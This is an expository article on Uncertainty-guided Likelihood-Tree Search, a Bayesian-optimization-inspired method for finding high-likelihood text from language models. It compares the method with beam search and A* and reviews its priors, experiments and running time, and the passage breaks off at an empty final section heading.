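# Agustinus Kristiadi and co-authors on uncertainty-guided search in language model decoding

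## Generating text as a search through a tree

Uncertainty-guided Likelihood-Tree Search (ULTS) is a method for finding high-probability text from a large language model with fewer runs of the model than the usual search procedures need. It treats possible texts as paths through a tree and uses probabilistic beliefs about the unexamined branches to choose where to look next and when to stop. Julia Grosse, Ruotian Wu, Ahmad Rashid, Philipp Hennig, Pascal Poupart and Agustinus Kristiadi introduced the method in July 2024 in *Uncertainty-Guided Optimization on Large Language Model Search Trees*. They worked at the University of Tübingen, the University of Waterloo and the Vector Institute, an AI research institute in Toronto.

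The paper exists in three versions. In October 2024 Grosse and colleagues posted a revision under the original title. The September 2025 version has a new title, "Uncertainty-Guided Likelihood Tree Search", and one more author, Cheng Zhang. It also widens the claim to a larger class of search problems in which every step has a probability, with language models as the main example. Grosse's doctoral thesis, *Regularization in Tree Search Algorithms* (2025), has a chapter based on this last version.

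Kristiadi is the last author, a place that usually goes to the person who had the idea and directed the project, according to Kristiadi's note on authorship in *Publication List*. Here the credit is shared more widely. Grosse credits Kristiadi with 25% of the ideas in the 2025 version, 25% of the experiments, 20% of the analysis and 35% of the writing. Grosse's own shares are 35%, 75%, 50% and 55%, so the work is mostly Grosse's, with Kristiadi as the second main contributor. Kristiadi was a postdoctoral fellow at the Vector Institute when the first two versions came out and became an assistant professor at Western University in Canada in July 2025, according to Kristiadi's *Resume*.

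The paper does not seem to have a conference or journal version yet. Kristiadi lists it once, as a 2024 contribution to AABI, a workshop on approximate Bayesian inference. In Grosse's thesis, defended in January 2026, the 2025 version is still a preprint under review.

### The tree and its size

A language model generates text one token at a time, where a token is a word or a piece of a word. Given the text so far, the model assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary, and a rule picks the next one. Decoding is the repetition of this step until the text is complete. The simplest rule draws each token at random according to the model's probabilities. In translation and summarization, however, people often want the text with the highest overall probability under the model, which makes decoding an optimization problem.

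Text generation can be represented as a tree with the prompt at its root. Each branch adds one possible next token and leads to a node, which stands for the text so far. That node then branches in the same way. A leaf is a complete text, which ends at either a special end-of-text token or a length limit.

If the vocabulary has b tokens and each text is d tokens long, the tree has b^d paths from the root to the leaves. Grosse and colleagues put b between about 32,000 and 256,000 for current models. Even with the smaller vocabulary, texts of only 50 tokens give 32,000^50 paths, or roughly 10^225, which is too many to check.

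The probabilities of the tree's branches are unknown at the start. Finding those below a node requires running the model on that node's partial text. Each run is called a node expansion, and expansions account for most of the search's computation. A good search procedure therefore reaches a very probable leaf after few expansions.

The quantity to maximize is the path likelihood, which is the product of the token probabilities along the way:

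path likelihood = c₁ × c₂ × … × c_d

where c₁ is the probability of the first token after the prompt, c₂ that of the second given the first, and so on. The July 2024 version has a small example in which the prompt asks what NeurIPS (a machine-learning conference) is. The model gives "is" a probability of 0.25 and, after it, gives "a" a probability of 0.3. The path likelihood at that point is 0.25 × 0.3 = 0.075. Programs usually add logarithms instead of multiplying, because a product of many small numbers soon becomes too small for a computer to store accurately. The ranking of the texts stays the same.

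No factor in the product exceeds 1, so a path likelihood can only stay level or fall as the text grows. How far it will fall is unknown until the search expands the nodes further down. A node's optimal value is the highest path likelihood of any complete text that passes through it. In the example, the path likelihood of "is a" is 0.075, but the node's optimal value could be anything from just above zero to 0.075.

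If the optimal values were known, one could find the most likely sequence by starting at the root and always stepping to the child with the highest value. In principle, one can compute these values backwards from the leaves, giving each leaf the likelihood of its path and each earlier node the highest value among its children. But this requires visiting all 10^225 leaves.

### Greedy search and beam search

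Greedy search expands the root and moves to the child with the most probable next token. It repeats this step at each new node until the text ends. It never reconsiders a choice, so generating a text of d tokens takes d expansions.

Beam search hedges a little. It keeps k partial texts at once, where k is the beam width, and goes through the tree level by level:

1. Expand the root and keep the k most likely first tokens.
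2. Expand each of the k partial texts. With a vocabulary of b tokens this gives k × b candidates, each one token longer than before.
3. Rank all the candidates together by path likelihood, keep the best k and discard the rest.
4. Repeat the second and third steps until the texts are complete, then return the most likely one.

The third step ranks all the candidates together, so the search may keep several continuations of one partial text and none of another. With k = 1, the procedure is greedy search.

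Beam search of width k expands only the root at the first level and k nodes at each of the remaining d − 1 levels, for a total of 1 + (d − 1)k expansions if no text ends early. For 50 tokens, greedy search needs 50 expansions, a beam of width 5 needs 246 and a beam of width 20 needs 981. Because k is fixed, the number of expansions is the same whether the model assigns nearly all the probability to one next word at each step or spreads it over hundreds.

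Beam search is also myopic, meaning that it judges a partial text only by its likelihood so far. Suppose that a text consists of two tokens and that there are three possible openings, with probabilities 0.40, 0.35 and 0.25. After either of the first two, the best second token has probability 0.5. After the third opening the model is almost sure how to go on, and the best second token has probability 0.95. The best complete texts through the three openings then have these likelihoods:

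| Opening | Likelihood after one token | Best second token | Best complete text |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.40 | 0.50 | 0.200 |
| B | 0.35 | 0.50 | 0.175 |
| C | 0.25 | 0.95 | 0.2375 |

A beam of width 2 keeps A and B, drops C, and returns a text with likelihood 0.200. The best text starts with C, but beam search cannot return to C after dropping it, even when A and B turn out to be disappointing. A width of 3 would have found the best text in this example, but a real tree has tens of thousands of openings, and every increase in width adds computation at every level.

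Given all this, it is a little odd that beam search works as well as it does. Grosse discusses one attempted explanation, by the language researcher Clara Meister and colleagues in 2020. They proved that beam search exactly solves a modified problem, which is to find the k texts that maximize total likelihood minus a penalty for any step where the tokens' surprise (negative log probability) is higher than it had to be. They linked this to a hypothesis from cognitive science that speakers prefer to spread information evenly over an utterance. Grosse finds the theorem rather weak, with good reason. It holds only in the limit where the penalty outweighs everything else, and beam search minimizes that penalty by construction. The link to human speech is interesting, but beam search still lacks a strong theoretical explanation.

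### Looking ahead and going back

A* search, which dates from 1968, remedies both defects. It scores each unexpanded node by adding the reward so far to an estimate of the reward still to come. In decoding, the reward is the log-likelihood. At each step A* expands the node with the best score, at any depth in the tree, so it can return to an opening it passed over earlier. It always finds the best path if it never underestimates the reward still to come.

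Assuming that every remaining token will have probability 1 gives an estimate that meets this condition. In the example above, A* would then expand A, find nothing better than 0.200, expand B because 0.35 is still higher, expand C because 0.25 is still higher, and end with the right text at 0.2375. But it would have expanded every expandable node in the tree. On a tree of realistic size, such an optimistic estimate makes short partial texts look better than long ones almost everywhere, so the search uses up its budget near the root. A* needs a more accurate estimate, and it is not obvious where to get one for language.

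Monte Carlo tree search estimates the values of nodes by running trials. It walks down from the root to a node at the edge of the explored tree, choosing at each step between branches that have scored well and branches that it has rarely visited. It adds that node's children, plays one of them out to the end with random or semi-random choices, and passes the result back up the path to guide the next walk. This works well in games such as Go, where the winner is known only at the end. With a language model, each token of a trial completion needs another run of the model. A single trial of 40 tokens takes about 40 runs, nearly as many as a whole greedy search of a 50-token text, and gives little information about a node's optimal value.

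### Beliefs about what nobody has computed

In the example, beam search drops opening C while C's optimal value is still unknown. That value isn't random, because the model is a fixed function, and anyone with enough computing time could find it by expanding everything below C. Grosse and colleagues call this kind of ignorance computational uncertainty, meaning uncertainty that more computation would resolve. Beam search keeps or drops a node without considering this uncertainty about what lies below it.

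ULTS borrows its way of handling this ignorance from Bayesian optimization, a family of methods for finding the maximum of a function when every measurement is expensive. A chemist looking for the best temperature for a reaction, with each trial taking a day, has a problem of this kind. The chemist begins with a prior belief, a probability distribution over what the unknown yields might be before any trial. After each trial, Bayes' theorem turns the prior into a posterior belief, which takes the new result into account:

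p(θ | D) = p(D | θ) × p(θ) / p(D)

Here θ is the unknown quantity, D is the data, p(θ) is the prior, and p(θ | D) is the posterior. p(D | θ) is the probability of the data if θ is the true value, and p(D) is a constant that makes the posterior probabilities add up to 1.

The posterior does not by itself determine which temperature to try next. For that one needs an acquisition function, a score computed from the current belief for every candidate. The candidate with the highest score gets the next measurement, the belief changes, and the cycle begins again. A common choice is the upper confidence bound:

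a(x) = μ(x) + √β × σ(x)

where μ(x) is the expected value at x, σ(x) is the standard deviation of the belief there, and β sets how much weight uncertainty gets. With β = 1, a candidate with an expected yield of 50 and a standard deviation of 2 scores 52. Another with an expected yield of 47 and a standard deviation of 8 scores 55 and goes first, because it has more room to turn out well. Computing such scores takes time too, but far less than a day in the laboratory, or (in the case of decoding) a run of a large model.

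Most Bayesian optimization deals with smooth functions of continuous quantities such as temperature, where nearby inputs give similar outputs and one can find the best-scoring candidate by following the slope of the acquisition function. A tree of tokens has no such slope, but Grosse points out that one can apply an acquisition function to one set of children at a time while descending the tree, so the work of choosing grows only in proportion to the depth.

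Hennig, David Stern and Thore Graepel had built a method of this kind for game trees in 2010. As Grosse describes it, they split the optimal value of a position into v = g + Δ, where g is the position's value if all later moves are random and Δ is the extra gain from playing well. They assumed that each move shifts g by a random amount from a Gaussian distribution (the bell curve), so positions a few moves apart have similar scores. At the end of a game no decisions remain, so Δ is zero. From there they worked backwards, level by level, to estimate a distribution over Δ for earlier positions. Each step takes the maximum of several uncertain quantities, which is not exactly Gaussian, so they approximated it with a Gaussian.

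*Probabilistic DAG search* (Grosse, Zhang and Hennig, 2021) extended the idea to directed acyclic graphs, again with Gaussian beliefs. These graphs consist of one-way steps that never loop back, but unlike in a tree, several routes can lead to the same place. In tic-tac-toe, different orders of moves can produce the same board, and information about that board gained by one route should count for the others too.

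Neither method suits language models without changes. Both depend on trial completions, which take a lot of computation, as described above. A Gaussian belief also gives some probability to values below 0 and above 1, but a path likelihood always lies between 0 and 1. ULTS also divides a node's value into a known part and an unknown part, but it multiplies them instead of adding them, and its beliefs about the unknown part stay between 0 and 1.

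## How the method forms beliefs about unexplored branches and acts on them

For every node in the tree, ULTS writes the optimal value as

v = c × Δ

where c is the path likelihood from the prompt to the node. Δ is the remaining factor, the likelihood that the text gathers from the node to its end if every later choice is the best one. In the example with three openings, opening C has c = 0.25 and Δ = 0.95, so v = 0.2375. One run of the model on the parent node gives c exactly, while Δ stays unknown.

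Δ obeys a recurrence:

- At a leaf, Δ = 1.
- At any other node, Δ is the maximum over its children of (probability of the child's token × the child's Δ).

An exact calculation would need every leaf, so ULTS runs the recurrence on random samples. This requires an assumption about what next-token distributions usually look like.

### Two priors over next-token probabilities

All versions of the paper offer the same two priors. One is the symmetric Dirichlet distribution, a probability distribution over probability distributions. It gives a set of token probabilities p₁, …, p_b a density proportional to

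(p₁ × p₂ × … × p_b)^(α − 1)

With α = 1, every set of probabilities is equally likely. A smaller α makes lopsided sets more likely, where a few tokens have nearly all the probability, and a larger α makes even sets more likely. "Symmetric" means that the prior is the same for every token.

Useful values of α are very small because the vocabulary is so large. With 32,000 tokens and α = 0.1, two tokens drawn from the same distribution would match about 0.03% of the time on average. They would match 24% of the time with α = 0.0001 and 86% of the time with α = 0.000005.

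In the July 2024 version, Grosse and colleagues report that fitting α by maximum likelihood, the standard method, gave a value of around 0.1 and worked badly. They suspect either numerical problems or a mismatch of aims, since the α that best describes whole distributions may not best describe their largest entries, which matter most for Δ. So they picked α by eye, comparing histograms of the largest token probability in real model outputs with histograms from the Dirichlet. This is informal but takes much less computation than running the whole search with many values of α.

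The other prior is empirical. The model greedily continues sample texts from the dataset (1,000 for each combination of dataset and model in the experiments), and the method stores the next-token distribution at every step. A draw from the prior is a random pick from this collection. This prior needs no α and no assumption about the shape of the distributions, but it requires extra model runs and memory. Grosse's sample code in *ULTS*, the public software for the method, pools the distributions from all positions in the text, so this prior too is the same at every depth.

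### From single tokens to whole continuations

ULTS next turns the prior over single tokens into a prior over Δ, working backwards from the leaves. One level above the leaves, Δ is the largest next-token probability. ULTS draws N next-token distributions from the prior, takes the largest entry of each, and fits a Beta distribution to the N results. A Beta distribution covers the numbers between 0 and 1. Its density is proportional to Δ^(p − 1) × (1 − Δ)^(q − 1), and the parameters p and q set where the values lie and how widely they spread.

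One level further up, ULTS computes each sample of Δ from token probabilities and the Δ values of the children. Suppose the vocabulary has only three tokens and a draw from the prior gives them probabilities 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1. ULTS then draws a Δ for each of the three children from the Beta distribution of the level below, say 0.5, 0.9 and 0.6. The products are 0.35, 0.18 and 0.06, so this sample of Δ is the largest, 0.35. After N such samples, ULTS fits a new Beta distribution and repeats the process at each level up to the top of the tree.

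The Beta shape is an approximation, because nobody has a formula for the exact distribution of these maxima. Each fit also builds on the fit below it, so errors can accumulate in long texts.

The computation grows in proportion to the number of levels d, tokens b and samples N, or O(d·b·N). It uses the language model only to collect the empirical prior. For a depth of 250, a vocabulary of 32,256 and 1,000 samples, Grosse reports that it took 10 minutes and 50 seconds on a laptop processor. The software saves the result and reuses it for every later prompt with the same vocabulary size, depth and α.

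ULTS needs only one Beta distribution per level because it makes the strong assumption that all next-token distributions in the tree are independent draws from the same prior, whatever the text before them. All nodes at the same depth therefore share one distribution of Δ, and c carries no information about Δ. This makes the posterior very easy to compute, because once the model has supplied c, a posterior sample of v is a prior sample of Δ multiplied by c.

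These beliefs let ULTS compare partial texts of different lengths, which beam search never does. Suppose a 50-token text has two partial versions, one of 10 tokens with likelihood 0.01 and one of 40 tokens with likelihood 0.005. If the best continuation keeps about 90% of the likelihood at each step, Δ is roughly 0.015 for the shorter version and 0.35 for the longer. The longer version is then about twelve times as valuable, even though its likelihood so far is lower.

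The beliefs do not change the ranking between siblings, however. Δ has the same distribution for each sibling, so the child with the highest likelihood so far is also the one most likely to be best. ULTS can account for the possibility that opening C, with its likelihood of 0.25, has an unusually good continuation, but it cannot detect this in advance.

### The search loop

The search starts with the root and repeats four steps:

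1. **Selection.** Start at the root and move to the child that is best in the largest share of the N posterior samples. Repeat this from child to child until reaching a node that the search has not yet expanded.
2. **Expansion.** Run the language model on that node's text, keep the most likely next tokens as children, and give each child N samples of v by multiplying its path likelihood by samples of Δ.
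3. **Backup.** Pass the new samples up the path to the root, replacing the older and vaguer ones there.
4. **Stopping check.** Compare the likelihood c* of the best complete text so far with the root's samples of v. Stop if the share of samples above c* is no larger than ε.

In symbols, the score of a child in the selection step is

a(child) = (1/N) × (number of samples in which the child has the highest v among its siblings)

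and the share in the last step estimates the probability that something better remains in the tree. The experiments use ε = 0.1. The formula in the paper also counts samples in which v equals c*, but then the best text found so far would count as an improvement on itself and the search might never stop by this rule. The comparison has to be strict.

A small example with invented numbers (not from the paper) shows the loop at work. Texts are two tokens long, and after expanding the root the search has two branches, A with probability 0.6 and B with probability 0.4. It draws four samples of Δ for each:

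| Sample | A | B | Better branch |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.30 | 0.4 × 0.8 = 0.32 | B |
| 2 | 0.6 × 0.9 = 0.54 | 0.4 × 0.7 = 0.28 | A |
| 3 | 0.6 × 0.6 = 0.36 | 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.20 | A |
| 4 | 0.6 × 0.7 = 0.42 | 0.4 × 0.95 = 0.38 | A |

A is best in three of the four samples, so the search expands A. What happens next depends on what it finds there.

Suppose A's best complete text has a likelihood of only 0.24. Three of B's four samples are higher than that, so the estimated probability that B contains a better text is 75%. The search goes back, expands B, and finds a text with likelihood 0.4 × 0.7 = 0.28. Greedy search would have returned the text with 0.24. Beam search of width 2 would also have found the better text, with the same three expansions.

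If A's best text has likelihood 0.54 instead, none of B's samples reaches it. Nothing below B can exceed 0.4, so ULTS can stop without missing a more likely text. It has used two expansions, one fewer than beam search of width 2.

In the last case, A's best text has likelihood 0.39 and B's highest sample is 0.38, so ULTS stops. A* with the estimate "1" for all remaining tokens would have to expand B, because B's 0.4 exceeds 0.39. Stopping saves a step but carries a small risk. If B's best second token has a probability above 0.975, ULTS has missed the best text, though that text's likelihood is at most 0.01 higher.

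Four samples give only a rough estimate, but the method does not seem to need many. On 100 translation sentences, Grosse found that the average log-likelihood rose from −9.45 with one sample per node to −9.07 with ten, with no further gain from using up to 1,000.

### Passing samples upward, and the cap on each level

The backup step has two variants, each with its own version of selection. The more obvious one follows the recurrence by setting each of the parent's samples to the highest of its children's corresponding samples. In the other, the parent copies all the samples of the child that is most often best.

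Suppose one child has the samples 0.30, 0.28 and 0.20 and its sibling has 0.25, 0.24 and 0.29. Taking the larger value in each sample gives the parent 0.30, 0.28 and 0.29, with an average of 0.29. Copying the first child, which is best in two of the three samples, gives an average of only 0.26. The copying variant therefore rates the newly expanded branch slightly lower, and the search explores its neighbours sooner. The gap between the two variants is largest when the children's values are close.

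Grosse and colleagues use the copying variant by default because the other variant, which takes the maximum each time, tended to explore too little in their tests. Both take the same amount of computation. The choice is a little awkward in theory, since the probabilistic model implies taking the maximum, and copying deliberately underrates branches that the search has already opened. Copying seems to be a practical correction for a model that otherwise settles too early.

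ULTS also has a cap, k_max, on the number of nodes it can expand at each depth, and it stops once it has reached k_max complete texts. For texts of d tokens, this limits the search to 1 + (d − 1) × k_max expansions, the same number as beam search of width k_max. But ULTS can stop earlier or expand fewer nodes at depths where one continuation is clearly ahead.

The cap also limits how far the search can go back. In the example with three openings, ULTS would open A and B before C, because they have higher likelihoods so far. With k_max = 2, it could never open C and would miss the best text, as beam search of width 2 does. With k_max = 3, it could open C if enough samples of Δ for C were above 0.8, the value Δ must exceed for C to beat the 0.200 already found through A.

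### ULTS as Bayesian optimization

The parts of ULTS correspond closely to those of Bayesian optimization:

| Bayesian optimization | ULTS |
|---|---|
| Expensive measurement | Node expansion |
| Unknown quantity | Optimal value of each node |
| Prior belief | Dirichlet or empirical prior, and the Beta distributions derived from it |
| Posterior belief | Samples of Δ multiplied by the path likelihood |
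| Acquisition function | Share of samples in which a child is best |

The usual prior in Bayesian optimization is a Gaussian process, a distribution over functions that links nearby inputs, so a chemist who measures the yield at 80 degrees also learns something about 82 degrees. ULTS instead searches a discrete tree with values between 0 and 1, and expanding a node updates the beliefs about that node and its ancestors but not about other branches. Its measurements are also less complete than the chemist's, because most expansions reveal only one more factor in the product that gives a text's likelihood, and only those that complete a text reveal its full likelihood.

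The acquisition function is related to Thompson sampling, a rule from 1933 for choosing between options with uncertain payoffs. Thompson sampling draws one random value for each option from the current belief and takes the option with the highest value, so the probability of choosing an option equals the probability that it is the best. ULTS draws N values for each option and takes the one that most often has the highest value, which Grosse and colleagues describe as a generalization of Thompson sampling. With N = 1, the two rules make the same choice from a given set of draws. With a large N, the search almost always takes the child with the highest probability of being best. ULTS also stores its samples when it creates a node, whereas Thompson sampling makes fresh draws for every decision.

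### Relation to other search methods

Δ has the same role in ULTS as the estimate of the remaining reward has in A*, though it is a distribution instead of a single number. ULTS doesn't guarantee finding the best path, but it can stop when a better text is improbable, even if one is still possible, as in the last case of the worked example.

Grosse and colleagues motivate the method by arguing that a search can be greedier when the model concentrates its probability on a few tokens. A small α describes such a model, yet they report that a smaller α leads to more exploration. The comparison with A* helps explain this apparent contradiction.

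If the model is concentrated, the top token gets an observed likelihood of, say, 0.95, its rivals share the rest, and there is little reason to go back to them. Lowering α changes only the belief about unexplored branches, not the observed likelihoods. With a small α, each remaining step should have one token with a probability close to 1, so Δ is close to 1 and every unopened branch seems likely to keep nearly all its likelihood. In the worked example, samples of Δ around 0.98 would have put B at 0.392, just above A's 0.39, and the search would have continued. As α approaches 0, Δ approaches 1 everywhere and ULTS without its cap becomes A* with an estimate of 1. In practice, α therefore controls how much computation the search uses.

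Best-first beam search, which Clara Meister, Tim Vieira and Ryan Cotterell published in 2020, also expands promising nodes first, as A* does. But it is designed to return the same texts as ordinary beam search with less work, so it makes the same mistakes. ULTS is meant to find more probable texts as well as expand fewer nodes.

ULTS takes the cycle of selection, expansion and backup from Monte Carlo tree search but leaves out the trial completions. Monte Carlo tree search needs those completions to estimate a node's value because it starts without a prior. ULTS has its Beta distributions before the search begins, and sampling from one takes almost no compute. This works because every token has its own reward, which is its probability. The Beta distributions do not apply when the reward appears only at the end, as when a finished program passes or fails its tests. Researchers have mostly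 used Monte Carlo tree search for such problems.

### How far the independence assumption holds

Grosse and colleagues acknowledge that next-token distributions in real text are neither independent nor identically distributed. In the July 2024 version, they describe one likely failure. If a path contains many improbable tokens, the text turns into gibberish, the next token becomes harder to predict, and the model's distributions may become almost uniform. The true Δ on such paths is then much lower than the prior suggests. A larger α there would be more accurate, but they saw no simple way to vary α across the tree and keep the computation manageable.

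Kristiadi and co-authors fit α to outputs along likely paths, and they argue that errors on unlikely paths matter less because the search seldom chooses them. They also argue that overestimating a branch may do less harm than underestimating it. A* needs optimistic estimates to guarantee that it finds the best path. Max-value entropy search, a form of Bayesian optimization, tends to overestimate the maximum, and its developers argue that strategies based on upper bounds still approach the best possible result, while those based on lower bounds may not.

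The argument is reasonable for gibberish. An overrated branch wastes some expansions before further search shows that it is poor. With a small k_max, though, these expansions use up the places at a given depth and can keep the search from reaching a better text.

The assumption can also fail in the other direction, and this defence does not help there. When a model begins to recite a famous speech or a standard legal clause, every later token may have a probability near 1. The true Δ is then far higher than the prior predicts, but the search might stop before reaching those tokens, especially if the first words were improbable. Grosse and colleagues found that their choice of α for the Dirichlet prior was slightly too pessimistic, so the search could stop too early. They also found that real models' largest token probabilities tend to cluster around two separate values, which the Dirichlet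 did not fully capture.

Another objection is that the Dirichlet prior is symmetric even though some words are more common than others. A convincing reply is that Δ depends on the size of the highest product and not on which token attains it, so shuffling the tokens' probabilities would leave the distribution of Δ unchanged. This reply does not address the independence assumption.

ULTS also uses one prior for a whole dataset, even though some prompts are easier to continue than others. Grosse and colleagues suggest preparing Beta distributions for several values of α in advance and choosing one for each prompt. This would add no work during the search, but it would require a rule for judging how predictable a text will be before the model has written it.

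## What the experiments found against beam search

### Artificial trees

Grosse and colleagues began with small artificial trees, on which the independence assumption holds exactly. Each tree had 8 branches at every node and a depth of 5, giving 32,768 complete paths. The probabilities at each node came from a symmetric Dirichlet distribution with α set to 0.1, 0.2, 0.5 or 0.8, and ULTS received the true α. Beam search ran with widths from 1 to 7, which required between 5 and 29 expansions. ULTS had no cap on expansions per level, and it chose among all unexpanded nodes instead of walking down from the root.

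ULTS had a better trade-off between likelihood and expansions than beam search at every α. The best path in the trees had an average likelihood of about 0.2 at α = 0.1 and less than 0.01 at α = 0.8, so the advantage did not depend on the model being nearly certain at each step.

ULTS could have lost this test even with the right α, because its Beta distributions are approximations and its stopping rule can end the search too early. The test can therefore reveal faults in the algorithm, but not whether the prior suits a language model, since here the prior is correct by construction. Beam search also has no way to use α, so part of ULTS's advantage may come from that extra information.

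The 2025 version adds A* with an estimate of 1 for all remaining tokens. This is a useful control because A* can also go back and finds the best path without knowing α, so it can do worse than ULTS only by expanding more nodes. Grosse's thesis reports that ULTS still did better at every α, which suggests that ULTS benefits from its beliefs about Δ as well as from being able to go back.

### Continuing and summarizing texts

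For the language model tests, Grosse and colleagues used GPT-2, which OpenAI released in 2019, and Llama-2-7b, which has 7 billion parameters and which Meta released in 2023. The models continued Wikipedia and CNN Daily Mail articles and summarized Reddit posts from the TL;DR dataset.

| Dataset | Texts | Tokens in the prompt | Tokens generated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wikipedia | 332 | 200 | 20 |
| CNN Daily Mail | 790 | 300 | 60 |
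| Reddit TL;DR | 1,000 | Varies | 40 |

Every method had to generate exactly this number of tokens, even when the model would have ended the text sooner. Fixing the length makes the comparison fair, because longer texts tend to have lower likelihoods, but it is an unnatural constraint for summaries.

In the July 2024 version, the only competitor is beam search, with widths of 1, 2, 3, 4, 5, 10 and 20. The October 2024 version adds six others:

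- Multinomial beam search adds randomness to the choice of partial texts.
- Nucleus sampling draws each token from the smallest group of likely tokens whose probabilities reach a set total.
- Best-of-k sampling draws k complete texts and keeps the best.
- Contrastive search penalizes tokens that resemble the earlier text too closely.
- Speculative decoding guesses several tokens ahead and has the model check them together, which saves time.
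- DoLa compares the predictions of different layers of the model to make its statements more accurate.

The 2025 version adds A* here too. Most of the six are designed for something other than finding the most probable text, so beating them on likelihood shows little. The comparisons with beam search and A* are more informative.

The main figures come from experiments on TL;DR with GPT-2 and are the same in both 2024 versions. ULTS with the empirical prior and k_max = 20 reached an average log-likelihood of −18.31 with 137.9 expansions, while beam search of width 5 reached −21.33 with 196 expansions.

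These are natural logarithms, so the gap of 3.02 means that a typical ULTS summary was about 20 times (e^3.02) as probable as a typical one from beam search. This figure is a geometric mean, so the ratio for a single post can be quite different. Spread over 40 tokens, the gap raises the average probability per token only from about 0.59 to 0.63. ULTS also used 30% fewer expansions than beam search, and less than a fifth of the 781 that its cap allowed, which is the number a beam of width 20 would have used.

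The advantage does not seem to depend on the copying variant of the backup step. With the variant that takes the maximum, ULTS still needed fewer expansions than beam search, and on Llama-2-7b it found texts of similar or higher likelihood.

### Which prior to use

The Dirichlet prior, here with α = 0.0001, led to less exploration than the empirical prior because of its slight pessimism about Δ.

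Suppose the best complete text so far has a likelihood of 0.010 and an unopened branch has a likelihood so far of 0.05. The branch can lead to a better text only if its Δ is above 0.2. If the true Δ is 0.25 but nearly all the samples from the prior are below 0.2, ULTS stops and misses the better text. Raising k_max would not help, because the stopping rule ends the search before it reaches that cap. The empirical prior avoids some of this error because it uses the model's own next-token distributions.

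Grosse and colleagues recommend the Dirichlet prior when the main goal is to reduce computation. It performed about as well as a narrow beam search with fewer expansions, but α needs tuning. They recommend the empirical prior when the likelihood of the text matters more and some extra exploration is acceptable. This prior still needed fewer expansions than beam search.

The first recommendation in the October 2024 version is to use a Dirichlet prior "with low concentration". This is confusing because a smaller α leads to more expansions. The advice probably refers to the value of 0.0001 used in the tests, not to the smallest possible α.

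### Translation

In one test in the July 2024 version, ULTS did worse than beam search when α was 0.0001, the value used in the other tests. The task was to translate 1,000 German sentences from WMT-19, a standard translation dataset, into English with a version of Llama-2-7b trained for translation. This time the search could end a text at the end-of-text token. With α = 0.00005, ULTS found much more probable translations than beam search and ran the model far less often. Reusing a value of α from another task could therefore make ULTS perform worse than beam search.

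The October 2024 version has a different translation test, from English to German, with 1,000 WMT-19 sentences and Google's T5-large model. Here α was apparently 5 × 10⁻⁶. Both this version and the thesis print 5 × 10⁶, which must be a misprint because that value would make almost every token equally likely. ULTS found translations with a higher average likelihood than beam search and expanded fewer nodes at every width tested.

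The October version also reports BLEU, a score from 0 to 1 for how many words and short phrases a translation shares with a human one. For all methods, BLEU peaked at widths of around 3 and then fell, even though the likelihood kept rising. So the more probable texts that ULTS found with a large k_max were not better translations by this measure. In this task, the practical gain from ULTS is that it could search at the useful widths with fewer expansions.

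Three sample translations show that log-likelihood and BLEU score are only loosely connected. In the third, about French troops withdrawing from Bavaria, the ULTS translation has a log-likelihood of −13.111 and a BLEU score of 0.458. The beam search translation is about 1.4 times as probable, with a log-likelihood of −12.754, but its BLEU score is 0.400. The two German sentences differ only in the position of "schließlich" ("finally"). ULTS scores higher because it places the word just before the verb, as the human translator did.

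In the first sample, about outdated maps, ULTS scores higher on both measures, with a BLEU score of 0.189 against 0.0 for beam search. But the beam search translation is good German. It scores zero because it shares too few phrases with the one human translation. Grosse and colleagues chose these samples from sentences where ULTS had the better BLEU score, so they don't show how often ULTS translates better. In most other cases, the two methods produced the same text.

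### Writing code

Grosse's thesis also reports a test on HumanEval, a set of 164 short programming problems, with DeepSeek Coder 1.3B, a small model for writing code. The programs could be up to 500 tokens long and could end earlier. The main results were:

| Method | Problems solved | Average log-likelihood | Expansions | Seconds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Greedy search | 14.0% | −28.0 | 399 | 13.6 |
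| Beam search, k = 2 | 29.3% | −22.1 | 497 | 8.5 |
| A*, k_max = 2 | 34.8% | −17.0 | 268 | 7.2 |
| ULTS, k_max = 2 | 25.0% | −16.6 | 135 | 4.4 |
| ULTS, k_max = 3 | 34.8% | −15.5 | 147 | 4.9 |

With k_max = 3, ULTS solved as many problems as A* with k_max = 2, using little more than half the expansions. But with k_max = 2, it solved fewer problems than beam search of the same width (41 against 48), even though its programs were far more probable. The test included no beam wider than 2, so it is unclear whether ULTS with k_max = 3 would beat beam search of width 3.

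The likelihoods in this table are also hard to compare, because the programs differ in length. Every token in a finished text requires an expansion, so the ULTS programs with k_max = 2 were at most 135 tokens long on average. Beam search went to a depth of about 249 tokens, judging by its number of expansions. Some of the difference in likelihood may come from ULTS returning shorter programs.

### Running time

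Fewer expansions do not always mean less waiting. On TL;DR with Llama-2-7b, the October 2024 version gives these times per prompt:

| Method | Seconds |
|---|---|
| Beam search, k = 5 | 2.158 |
| ULTS, k_max = 3 | 4.622 |
| ULTS, k_max = 5 | 5.177 |

ULTS took more than twice as long as beam search, even with a smaller width. The probabilistic calculations caused little of the slowdown. In the July 2024 version, Grosse and colleagues found that sampling and choosing a node took little time compared with running the model. In the thesis's translation test, increasing the samples per node from 10 to 1,000 raised the average time only from 3.63 to 3.72 seconds.

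The delay comes from running the model on one text at a time. A graphics processor can often handle a batch of several texts in little more time than it needs for one. Beam search can use batches because all k partial texts at a level are available before it expands any of them. With a width of 5 and 40 tokens, it can do its 196 expansions in 40 batches, at about 0.054 seconds each. ULTS waits for the result of each expansion before it chooses the next node.

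If a batch takes no longer than a single run, ULTS can at best match beam search's speed on texts of a fixed length, however good its beliefs are. It needs at least one expansion per token, so a 40-token text takes at least 40 runs in a row, while beam search needs at most 40 batches.

The code test gave a different result because ULTS finished after fewer runs. All the methods in the table took roughly 0.03 seconds per run or batch. Beam search went through about 249 batches of two, while ULTS with k_max = 2 made 135 single runs and took about half the time. Greedy search was the slowest because its programs were the longest.

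Batching also needs memory, and the amount grows with model size, text length and batch size. If memory can hold only one text at a time, beam search loses its advantage. At 0.054 seconds per run, its 196 expansions on TL;DR would take about 10.6 seconds, twice as long as ULTS with k_max = 5. This estimate is rough because a single run may be somewhat faster than a batch of five.

Grosse and colleagues suggest a version of ULTS that expands several nodes at once, much as batch Bayesian optimization selects several experiments to run in parallel. The search would have to choose the second node before seeing the result of expanding the first, so it would expand some branches it would otherwise have skipped. This could still be worthwhile if the extra expansions take almost no additional time. The thesis still lists this version as future work.

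### How far the advantage extends

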